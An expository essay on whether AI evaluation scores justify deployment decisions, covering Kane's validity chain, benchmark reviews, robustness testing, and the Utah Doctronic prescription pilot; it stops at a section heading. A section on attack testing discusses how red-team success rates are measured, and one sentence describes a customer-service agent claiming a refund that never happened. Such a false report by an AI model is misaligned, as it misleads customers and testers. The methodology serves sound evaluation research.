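# Whether an evaluation score justifies deploying an AI system (decisional validity)

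## What must be true for a score to justify a deployment decision

People who deploy an AI system can usually cite a test result, such as a benchmark score (the system's mark on a standard set of test problems), a rate of agreement with experts, or a pass on a test suite. Whether such a result supports the decision to deploy is an old question in educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to defend admitting a student or licensing a doctor based on a test score. AI evaluation researchers have begun to use that field's answers.

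A small case illustrates most of the difficulties. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed research papers that introduce benchmarks for large language models. A keyword search found 2,189 candidates, which they first screened with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They checked the model against human labels on a sample of 50 papers, where its F1 score was 84%. The 522 papers it selected went to human experts, and the other 1,667 were excluded on the model's output alone.

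F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision ($P$) is the share of the papers the model kept that belonged, and recall ($R$) is the share it kept of all the papers that belonged. An F1 of 84% could therefore mean a precision of 95% and a recall of 75%, or the reverse. The difference matters a lot for this decision, because a reviewer can remove a wrongly kept paper in a few minutes but never sees a wrongly dropped one.

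Human reviewers accepted 445 of the model's 522 picks, so at least 445 were right. If the 84% held for all the papers screened, the published counts imply that about 90 to 200 papers met the model's criteria but were excluded. That loss is probably tolerable in a literature review that reports percentages, provided the excluded papers resemble the ones that were kept. The same 84% would be a poor reason to let a model discard chest X-rays that no person has seen.

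The 84% is a *score*, the number or grade that an evaluation yields for a particular system under particular conditions. Letting the model discard papers is a *deployment decision*, a choice to put a system into use, widen its use, or let it act with less human review. *Decisional validity* is how well evidence and argument support using a given score to make a given deployment decision. This is a working name, not an established term. Test theorists speak of the validity of score interpretations and uses, and writers on AI speak of construct validity or justified use.

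### Four inferences between a performance and a decision

The most useful tool for judging whether a score justifies deployment comes from the test theorist Michael Kane. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) starts by criticizing his profession's standards, which explained at length how to collect each kind of evidence about a test but gave almost no help in choosing which kind a particular case needed. Test developers could therefore collect whatever evidence was convenient and treat it as sufficient.

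Kane proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, finding its assumptions, and focusing research on the weakest ones. He called the reasoning the interpretive argument and the case for believing it the validity argument. Here, the term *validity argument* covers both. It is the chain of claims, each needing evidence, that leads from a score to a decision.

Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra without much error, and that the cutoff score is right. Kane adds three assumptions that the college has left unstated. First, the remedial course must improve how students later do in calculus. If it doesn't, even a flawless algebra test is a bad basis for placement. Second, students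 who pass the test must have little to gain from the remedial course. Third, placement must be a better use of money than redesigning calculus so that everyone can follow it.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for people who assess doctors and nurses in simulators, lists the four inferences in Kane's later version of the chain: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

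**Scoring** is the inference from an observed performance to a mark. It assumes that the mark captures what mattered in the performance, and the evidence for this is how the testers wrote the questions, tried out the marking rules and trained the raters. The inference fails when the mark is wrong. This can easily happen when language model benchmarks use exact matching, in which a program accepts only an answer identical to the key, because a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the marking.

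**Generalisation** is the inference from that mark to the whole range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, which Kane calls the "universe of generalisation" (*Reflections on a framework for validation*, 2015). The claim is that other tasks from this range would have given about the same result. Evidence comes from the sampling plan, the number of items and the consistency of results across items and raters.

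This inference fails if the test has too few items or if the items are unrepresentative. If the 50 papers in the sifting case were a random draw, about 12 to 16 would have belonged in the review, and one more miss would have lowered recall by six to eight percentage points. An unrepresentative selection is harder to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The setters chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark doesn't measure performance with larger numbers, however many questions it has.

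**Extrapolation** is the inference from performance on test tasks to performance in real use. Cook and Hatala observe that people almost always want to know how a trainee will perform on a patient rather than in a simulator. The evidence they list includes the realism of the test, its correlation with measures taken in real settings, and whether known experts outscore novices. The paper-sifting case requires little extrapolation, since the model went on to sort papers much like those in the sample. Far more is required to infer how a model will perform in a clinic from its answers to multiple-choice questions on a medical licensing exam. Kane adds that extrapolation is hard to separate from generalisation in practice, because testers almost never draw a truly random sample of the tasks they care about.

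**Decision** is the step from real performance to action. It requires that acting on the score do more good than the alternatives, taking into account the harm that errors cause. A sound measurement can justify one decision but not another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. PSA is often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers that screening finds often does not improve the outcome. Doctors still use the test to follow the disease in men they have already diagnosed and treated.

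Whether the score justifies deploying the sifting model depends on recall, which F1 obscures by combining it with precision. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a guide to the risk-assessment tools that American courts and prisons use, cautions practitioners against judging a tool by one metric alone, and the sifting model is a good example of why. Reporting recall separately, or having a person read a few dozen of the rejected papers, could have strengthened the case for deployment with little extra work.

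The four inferences form a chain, so extra evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. Adding ten thousand test questions will strengthen the generalisation inference but not the extrapolation inference. Kane expects most flaws to lie in doubtful assumptions, since errors of logic are easier to find and fix, and he considers unstated assumptions the most troublesome. Cook and Hatala add that the amount of evidence should rise with the stakes. A single F1 score on 50 papers can therefore be adequate for a low-stakes task such as sorting a reading list.

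### Reliability against validity

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when the test is repeated with another rater, on another day, or with an equivalent set of questions. Validity is whether the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, but taking its reading as a person's true weight is not valid.

People persistently confuse reliability with validity, and Kane cites an explanation from the test theorists Feldt and Brennan. A researcher can compute reliability from the test data alone, using rigorous mathematics, whereas validity requires outside evidence and a good deal of judgement. Researchers therefore tend to have a reliability figure and are tempted to use it in place of evidence for validity.

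A score can be reliable without being valid. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, discuss models that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers often train these models on re-arrest records because nobody has a record of all crime. But arrest rates differ by race even for offences that different groups commit at similar rates. Such a model could give the same defendant the same score every time, and predict re-arrest accurately, and still be quite wrong about who will reoffend. A highly unreliable measure, however, cannot be valid, as Coston and colleagues point out, because it mostly measures noise.

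Repeating an evaluation under the same conditions also does not measure robustness, which is how little a system's behaviour worsens when someone changes its inputs or conditions in specified ways.

### Where a result holds

Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group of people from which it came. Earlier evidence can help someone choose a test, but anyone who wants to rely on that evidence has to examine how the new situation differs. Even reliability can change from one group to the next, and it is typically lower when the people tested are very similar.

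For AI systems, the list of things that can differ is longer. The *domain of validity* of a result is the tasks, inputs, users, system versions, conditions and period for which someone has shown the result to hold. The domain of the 84% covers only one version of one model, three inclusion criteria, and papers from a handful of machine-learning and language-processing conferences. If the team had switched to a newer model halfway through, or used the same model on medical journals, they would have needed a new check. The newer model might well have been better, but without it they would not have known by how much, or whether the model made the same kind of mistakes.

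Cook and Hatala note that "validated" means only that somebody collected evidence. A reader still has to find out what the evidence was, whether it was favourable, and which setting it applies to. A written protocol can specify that setting before testing starts. Regulators use a similar concept, the purpose that a maker intends for its product.

### Whether the defence of a use belongs to validity

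Test theorists disagree about how much "validity" should cover, which affects who has to prove what before a system is deployed.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, gave the broad view its best-known form in 1989. He defined validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) begins with the definition from the professional standards that three American associations publish jointly. That definition similarly ties the interpretation of scores to the "proposed uses of tests". Kane also takes the broad view, because in his scheme the argument's last conclusion is the decision, and its assumptions include value judgements about outcomes.

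Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers this a mistake in the definition itself. He separates whether scores on an end-of-course biology exam reflect mastery of the curriculum from whether a school should use those scores to award diplomas. Strong evidence that the exam questions match the curriculum answers the first question but gives no further reason to make the exam a graduation requirement. Evidence that the requirement raised or lowered the dropout rate bears on the second question but not on whether the exam measures biology. Cizek concludes that the two bodies of evidence cannot be combined into one verdict, and he claims that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgement that Messick described.

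He would use "validity" only for the meaning of a score, and "justification of use" for whether the score should be used. A use can't be justified unless the score's meaning is valid, but it also needs separate evidence, which he groups into consequences, costs, alternatives to testing, and fairness.

Cizek concedes that, in rare cases, the consequences of a test expose a fault in what it measures. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. Men did worse because their longer arms had no room to move. Such cases may be more common with AI systems, where a surprising failure in use is often the first sign that a benchmark rewarded something other than the intended skill.

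Both camps use the PSA test for prostate cancer as an example. Cook and Hatala cite it to show that a test is only as good as the decisions it leads to. Cizek quotes the measurement specialist William Mehrens, who says that whether a high PSA reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate issue from the consequences of treatment. Both camps accept the medical facts and agree that a doctor needs both kinds of evidence before screening healthy men. They disagree about whether to judge the two separately. Messick himself separated them in 1975, when he called the quality of a measure a technical matter and its proper use an ethical one.

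Cizek's strongest point, that evidence about meaning cannot make up for missing evidence about use, is a good objection to an overall judgement that pools all the evidence. It is a much weaker objection to Kane's chain of inferences, in which a strong inference never made up for a weak one. Kane's reply, which Cizek quotes, was practical. The profession could move the evaluation of uses under another heading, but it would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice, which Cizek says it should do.

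The two views give different responsibilities to the deployer, meaning whoever makes the deployment decision. On Messick and Kane's view, a vendor cannot sell a valid score, because a score cannot be validated until someone specifies the decision it will support. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model with excellent accuracy but does not know what its doctors will do with the output, the gap in validity is as serious as a biased test set. If the hospital later lets the model act without review, that is a new use and needs a new validity argument.

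On Cizek's view, the vendor can properly establish what the score means, and the hospital can accept that part and write a separate defence of its own use, covering the consequences of false alarms and misses, what the system replaces, whether something cheaper would do, and which patients bear the errors. This division fits the way organisations buy software, and if the evidence for the score's meaning fails, nobody needs to argue about use. The risk is that the vendor finishes its part, someone labels the product "validated", and the hospital never writes its defence. The risk with the broad view is that a large body of evidence, nearly all of it about the test, appears to support the decision.

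Decisional validity covers both of Cizek's questions, since a decision to deploy requires an answer to each. His practice of keeping the evidence for each question separate is still worth adopting, because it makes it easy to see when one of them has none.

### Validity as a condition for using decision algorithms

Coston and colleagues applied these ideas to algorithms that inform official decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a report of child neglect. They argue that justified use requires at least validity, value alignment (the system's goals and behaviour comply with the values of the people affected) and reliability, which they define to include stability as the world changes.

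Validity comes first in their account. If a model predicts something other than what its users believe it predicts, checking whether its errors fall equally on different groups is of limited help, because the errors are measured against the wrong thing. They describe three ways a model can fail to match its task.

Attribute misalignment means that the inputs have no defensible connection with the outcome, as in attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces.

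Target misalignment means that the model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as re-arrest instead of crime, or medical spending instead of health. Spending understates how ill Black patients are because of racial bias in the care they receive. A subtler version arises when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. Suppose that in some families the risk of harm to a child is 40% if nobody steps in, and 5% once an agency provides support. If call workers have always sent such families for investigation, the records show 5%. A model trained on those records will rate the families as safe, and an agency that follows the model will stop providing the support that kept the risk low. (The percentages are invented, but Coston and colleagues describe the mechanism.) The model could still score very well on held-out historical records, because they contain the same distortion.

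Population misalignment means that the people in the data differ from the people the system will judge. For example, a lender sees defaults only among the applicants it approved. Coston and colleagues cite earlier work on consumer lending in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

Target and population misalignment are failures of extrapolation in Kane's terms, and the example of the families also involves the decision inference. Coston and colleagues add that a better score on the same data cannot reveal these failures. Detecting them requires asking where the data came from and what the agency really wants to know.

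To prompt that, they sketch a set of written questions. A team first describes the decision, then says what it would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. In child welfare, it might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares the oracle's answer with the recorded outcomes, such as a second call to the hotline, and works out for which families the two will differ. They prefer open questions to a checklist because a checklist tends to imply that the system will be deployed once every box is ticked, and they wanted the team to ask whether an algorithm is appropriate in the setting at all.

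Its authors call the proposal a skeleton, and they offer no trial showing that teams who answer the questions make better decisions. They also accept that perfect alignment is generally out of reach, if only because training data come from the past and predictions concern the future. The size of the mismatch is what matters in practice, and teams still have to measure it.

### What benchmark papers supply

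Much of the evidence available to deployers of language models comes from published benchmarks, so it matters how much of the validity argument those publications contain. Bean and colleagues, whose sifting model was the first example in this section, set out to measure this.

The review began with 46,114 papers from the main machine-learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and language-processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

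Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence for construct validity, which the authors define as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the other 84.0%, a reader cannot tell from the paper whether a two-point gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

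Other counts bear on particular inferences:

- On what the score means, 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- On generalisation, 12.3% took their test items solely from whatever datasets were readily accessible.
- On extrapolation, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

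These figures are imprecise. Two reviewers who independently coded a random sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few points between two of the percentages means little. The 53.4% is also a generous measure of quality, since it counts papers that offered some evidence, and an author's remark that the design captures what users want could qualify. The review stops at 2024, so it cannot show whether newer benchmarks do better.

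None of this can account for the size of the gap in statistical testing. That gap is also the easiest to close, because a deployer with the item-level results can compute the missing uncertainty in an afternoon. Evidence about real use takes longer to gather, because someone has to watch the system being used.

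## How this differs from robustness and attack testing

Developers who want more assurance than a benchmark score provides often turn to robustness tests and attack tests. A robustness test measures how much worse a system does when its inputs are changed, for example by rewording questions, blurring images or adding noise to laboratory values. In an attack test, also called red teaming, someone tries to make the system fail. Both are worth running, but neither shows whether the original score was a good reason to deploy, and a system can do very well on both while being unfit for the job.

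*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template from Meta for documenting AI evaluations, lists performance, robustness and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause failures) as separate properties. A deployer may need evidence about all three, and has to work out which ones the decision depends on.

### The two questions stated formally

"Robust" means little until someone says what must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make this point about the EU's AI Act, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate duties. Suppose a tester has chosen a set of disturbances $D$. Let $e_0$ be the system's error rate on the ordinary test, and $e_d$ its error rate after disturbance $d$. The system is robust to $D$, within a tolerance $t$, if

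$$e_d - e_0 \le t \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in } D.$$

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of the software for such tests, gives much the same definition in words. The inequality takes $e_0$ as given, and Tamponi and colleagues note that a robustness evaluation assumes someone has already established how well the system performs under standard conditions.

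The deployment decision depends on a different quantity. Let $e(z)$ be the error rate on requests of kind $z$, $u(z)$ the share of such requests in the intended use, and $b$ the highest error rate that the decision can tolerate. The deployer needs to know whether

$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_z u(z)\,e(z) \le b.$$

Nobody can observe $E_{\text{use}}$ before deployment, so the deployer has only the test result, $E_{\text{test}} = \sum_z v(z)\,e(z)$, where $v(z)$ is the share of each kind of request in the test. For the score to have decisional validity, the evidence must justify inferring from $E_{\text{test}}$ that $E_{\text{use}}$ is no higher than $b$, and deploying the system on that basis. The formula covers only part of that argument, because it doesn't show that $e(z)$ measures the right thing or that $b$ is the right limit.

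### A stable system with a misleading score

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants an AI system to answer customer requests without a person checking the answers, and it can accept wrong answers to at most 5% of requests.

| Kind of request | Error rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2% | 80% | 40% |
| Complex | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **4%** | **8%** |

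The system errs on $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 4\%$ of requests on the test and passes, but in real use it errs on $0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 12\% = 8\%$ and fails.

Suppose the company also runs a robustness test that rewords every request, and the answer changes in one case out of 200. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't help justify deployment, because the system gets the same complex requests wrong however the customer phrases them.

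The gap of four percentage points is the change in the share of complex requests (40 points) multiplied by the difference between the two error rates (10 points). If either had been small, the test result would have been a good guide. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a general version for comparisons between two models: one model's lead over another on a benchmark can differ from its lead under the intended mix by at most $L \times W_1$. Here $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the test items would have to move along a difficulty scale to match the intended mix, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. The same bound holds for a single system's error rate. If simple requests sit at 0 on the scale and complex ones at 1, the invented example has $W_1 = 0.4$ and $L = 0.10$, so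 the bound is 0.04, which equals the four-point gap.

Sun and colleagues then estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be spread evenly. The researchers use an even spread as the default when the intended use is unknown, but few real uses will have an even spread of difficulty. The finding therefore shows that many benchmarks weight some difficulty levels heavily, but not how much any of them would mislead a particular deployer.

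A mismatched mix is easy to correct if the testers report results for each kind of request. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes using task weights taken from deployment instead of the equal weights that benchmarks usually use. In the example, the overall error rate is $2\% + 10\% \times p$, where $p$ is the share of complex requests, so the system meets the limit as long as $p$ is at most 30%. The company can check whether it meets this condition by sampling real requests.

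Reweighting does not work if the test contains no complex requests. Similarly, Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that has no test items, its score may not change, however many times the testers repeat the run.

### A fragile system with a sound score

In the opposite case, also invented, trained maintenance staff at a factory use a system to sort their own fault reports, and nobody else has access to it. When the factory tested the system on a random sample of last year's reports, it misfiled 3%, below the limit of 5%. Someone who knew how to manipulate the system could make it misfile 90% of the reports they wrote.

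By any ordinary standard this system has poor resistance to attack. The 3% is still a good reason to use it for this job, because the sample matches the use and the use contains no attackers. (The factory is relying on its access controls here, and on its staff having no reason to cheat, so its validity argument should include both.)

Now suppose the factory lets outside contractors file reports, and some of them would benefit if a report were misfiled. If a share $q$ of reports is hostile, the error rate becomes $3\% + 87\% \times q$, which exceeds the limit once $q$ passes about 2.3%. The validity argument now depends on the system resisting attack, which was irrelevant when only staff used it, and the factory has no evidence that it does.

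Even that calculation is probably too optimistic. Attackers who succeed tend to come back, so $q$ won't stay fixed, and they cause the errors that benefit them. The factory would therefore do better to ask whether an attacker with a given amount of access and time could cause a particular costly outcome than to rely on an average error rate, which is the wrong measure here.

Natural disturbances are relevant in the same way. If a third of the documents that reach a system are bad scans, performance on bad scans is part of its performance in use. Tamponi and colleagues give the example that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist using a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

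### Whether broader robustness testing would be enough

Someone could object that the customer-service example only shows that the company's robustness test was too narrow. Many researchers count a change in the mix of inputs as a disturbance, and Bordes and colleagues include such shifts in their definition of robustness. On this view, the company should have tested the system on a harder mix as well as on reworded requests. An international technical report on neural networks, which the EU has adopted, goes further, describing robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". If a system did that, its test score would hold everywhere, and validity would not seem to be a separate question.

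A broad enough test would have caught the problem, as the objection says. But nobody can test every circumstance, so testers have to choose which ones to test, and choosing well requires knowing what the system is for. Tamponi and colleagues reject the "any circumstances" definition as too abstract to use, partly because a model can handle varied inputs in its own field and fail entirely outside it. The company would have discovered the 8% only if someone had asked how many real requests are complex.

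Testers can avoid needing the exact mix by requiring the system to meet the limit on every kind of request separately. If the error rate on complex requests were also below 5%, no mix could push the overall rate above 5%. This is often the right policy for dangerous uses, but it rejects systems that would have been fine. It would reject the example system for a use where only 10% of requests are complex and the overall error rate is 3%. Testers also need a complete list of the kinds of request.

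Broader testing helps much less when the baseline is bad or measures the wrong thing. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of moving objects, notes that a weak predictor may degrade little under new conditions because it already performed poorly. The benchmark therefore reports quality, measured against a naive predictor, separately from stability.

Robustness tests can miss that an evaluation measures the wrong thing, as with the models that predict re-arrest in place of crime. A tester could disturb the inputs in many ways and find the predictions stable. But every test would use re-arrest records as the correct answers, so none could reveal that those records don't accurately measure crime.

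### RISED as a test of the idea

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is close to the broad battery of tests that the objection calls for. It covers five dimensions and is meant to be run before deploying systems that advise clinicians.

Their first demonstration used 10,000 synthetic patients. They trained a standard classifier on 8,000 of them to predict an adverse clinical event and tested it on the other 2,000, where its AUROC was 0.961. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A dimension passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of its limit, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is inconclusive if the interval contains the limit.

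| Dimension | Main measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average share of patients whose yes/no result flips after a small change to the inputs (limit 5%) | 6.4% | Fail |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUROC between the best and worst patient groups (limit 0.05) | 0.059 | Inconclusive |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of patients reclassified when the decision threshold moves (limit 10%) | 19.9% | Fail |
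| Equity | Correlation between predicted risk and a measure of clinical need (at least 0.70) | 0.60 or 0.73, depending on the measure of need | Diagnostic only |
| Deployability | Time to process the 2,000 patients (limit 500 ms) | 1.4 ms | Pass |

Only Reliability is a robustness test in the sense of the first inequality above, and its result depended heavily on the choice of disturbances. Rescaling patients' ages by 5% or 6%, to imitate a change of units or coding, flipped as few as 2.5% of decisions. The stronger of two levels of random noise flipped 10.1%. Both age changes stayed under the 5% limit and both noise levels exceeded it, so a tester using only the age changes would have reported an average within the limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the flip score is a property of the chosen disturbances, not a fixed fact about the model.

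The verdict also depends on the limit. The same model would pass with a limit of 7.5% instead of 5%. The right limit depends on what happens to a patient whose result flips, and a hospital cannot learn that by disturbing the inputs.

The synthetic AUROC is not evidence of how the model would perform on real patients, because the researchers generated the outcome from the same variables that the model used. The real datasets are more informative, especially one with 99,492 hospital encounters of patients with diabetes. On that dataset, the disturbances flipped only 0.04% of decisions, but the AUROC was 0.636 and differed by 0.262 between the patient groups with the highest and lowest values. The decisions were probably so stable because the model put almost everyone's risk of readmission far below the 50% threshold, where small disturbances would rarely flip a decision. A hospital that looked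 only at Reliability would have approved a stable model that predicted readmission poorly.

Equity is the dimension that comes closest to testing whether the model predicts the right thing, but the results were inconclusive. Predicted risk met the 0.70 threshold when the researchers used the recorded outcome as the measure of need, but not when they used a count of other illnesses. They concluded that testing Equity properly requires a measure of need from outside the model's own data, such as a nurse's assessment. Until such a measure is available, they don't let Equity block a deployment.

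So the battery is useful largely because it goes beyond robustness, but the parts that do so have the ordinary problems of validity. The battery itself also needs validating. Its default limits come from published conventions, and nobody has yet checked them against what happens after deployment. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that good results do not justify even a silent trial, in which a model runs in the background without affecting care.

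### Attack scores need validity too

Attack testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attack goals that they achieved. Deployers use it to decide which of two systems is safer, or whether a new safeguard works. It can mislead them in the same ways as any other evaluation score.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity.

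One of their examples is a published comparison between two kinds of attack, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 31%, the researchers judged a single response to each harmful request. For the 89%, they collected 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on any single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The two rates measured different things, so comparing them could not show which kind of attack was more effective. The number of tries a deployer should assume depends on how many a real attacker would get.

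Errors in marking can also create a difference where none exists. Usually a program, often another language model, judges whether each attack succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

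Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This implies that the judge recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system.

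The requests used in a test can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in a widely cited set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. The original study had reported success rates above 80% on these ten for two OpenAI models. They found that answering only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

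Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, measured how much such a check can matter. They attacked models that return a choice, a judgement or a score instead of free text, using edits meant to leave the right answer unchanged. They then had two other language models answer the edited items, and counted an attack only if both still reached the original answer. This lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 36.6% on the model they had used to develop the attacks.

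The check also changed which models looked safest. Of the five other models in that comparison, Bosun had the lowest attack success rate before the check (38.9%) and the highest after it (22.5%). A buyer who ranked the five on the unchecked figures would therefore have put Bosun first. The comparison is rough, because each model's rate covers only the items it originally answered correctly. The check may also be too strict, since an edit can confuse the checking models without changing the right answer.

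In a later test of 30 models, Lan and colleagues found that the edits succeeded 11.4% of the time against the most resistant model, but a different kind of attack got that same model to give the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. A deployer whose users might try the second attack would learn little about that risk from the 11.4% figure.

### What a failed or passed attack test can justify

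*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) extends the argument from scores to whole products. All three writers work at Microsoft, and Palia also co-wrote the paper on attack success rates, so the two papers are not independent. They use "illusion" to mean the appearance of safety when people treat the existence of a result as enough evidence for a claim that goes beyond what anyone measured.

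They describe six problems: finding the risks particular to a product, testing under realistic conditions, interpreting the metric, checking what actually happened, applying results from one configuration to another, and judging how much evidence a decision needs. For example, a customer-service agent may say that it has issued a refund when no money has moved, so a tester who reads only the conversation will mark a failure as a success. A model's results also may not apply to a product built on it, because the product may add permissions that create new dangers or access controls that make a known weakness harmless.

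Attack testing can find failures, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Testers look for failures where they expect to find them, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often the product will fail in ordinary use.

An attack test that finds no failures is hard to interpret for the same reason. If 300 random draws from real use produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce 300 successes in a row only about one time in twenty. We can't infer a similar limit from 300 failed attacks, because a real attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and can adapt after each failure. Palia and colleagues write that a finite set of tests cannot establish coverage of all plausible attacks, and that a red-team result is evidence about the search the testers carried out.

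The evidence a deployer needs depends on the decision. One confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Choosing between two configurations requires tests under matched conditions. Deployment may also require evidence about outcomes in the particular product, assumptions about who will use it, and monitoring afterwards. An attack test that is enough to justify restricting access can therefore be quite inadequate to justify deployment.

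Palia and colleagues propose a written record to make such gaps visible. It ties one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. The record starts with the decision, then sets out the claim the decision requires, the evidence for that claim, what the evidence does not settle, and who accepts the remaining uncertainty. "Insufficient evidence" is an allowed outcome. They warn that the record could become mere form-filling, and they have not tested whether using it changes decisions.

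## Prescription renewals in Utah and a score from urgent care

Doctronic, a New York company, runs an AI system that questions patients by text chat and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. In January 2026 Utah announced that the system would also renew prescriptions, under an agreement that temporarily waives some of the state's licensing rules. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

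A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Doctronic told regulators that its AI system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Utah pilot, however, was for renewing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

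The state based its decision to go ahead on more than the score. The Utah Department of Commerce later explained, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggested changes. But the study behind the score was the only measured evidence of clinical performance in the company's proposal.

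### How the company measured agreement

The study is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), all of whom own shares in Doctronic. They studied 500 consecutive online consultations from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note containing at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A human clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.0 compared the two plans and classified them as compatible in 496 cases.

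The researchers told this judge to count two plans as consistent if the core approach was similar, even if the drugs and doses differed. Ibuprofen and naproxen counted as a match, as did a one-line plan and a much longer one that took a similar approach. This is fairly sensible for urgent care, where two good doctors may well choose different painkillers. In a renewal, though, the question is whether this patient should keep taking this drug at this dose, and the researchers had told the judge to tolerate differences in drug and dose.

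The clinicians also received the AI's note before they saw the patient, which Hayat and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled them towards the AI's view. One of the four pairs of notes they publish suggests how. The AI thought a woman's sore throat was probably viral and proposed antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it, but wrote in the note's plan only that they had gone over the "plan of care from intake" with the patient, apparently meaning the AI's plan. The judge recorded the two plans as agreeing.

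Agreement on the diagnosis was lower, at 81%. A physician reviewed the 97 pairs in which the judge had found no match between the main diagnoses. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 of them and the clinician's in 9, found that the diagnoses were the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. The comparison was not blind, because the physician could easily tell which notes the AI had written.

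Nobody followed the patients to find out whether either plan worked. Hayat and colleagues write that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". In its proposal to the state, Doctronic nevertheless cited the study as showing the "accuracy of our model".

### A precise figure for a different task

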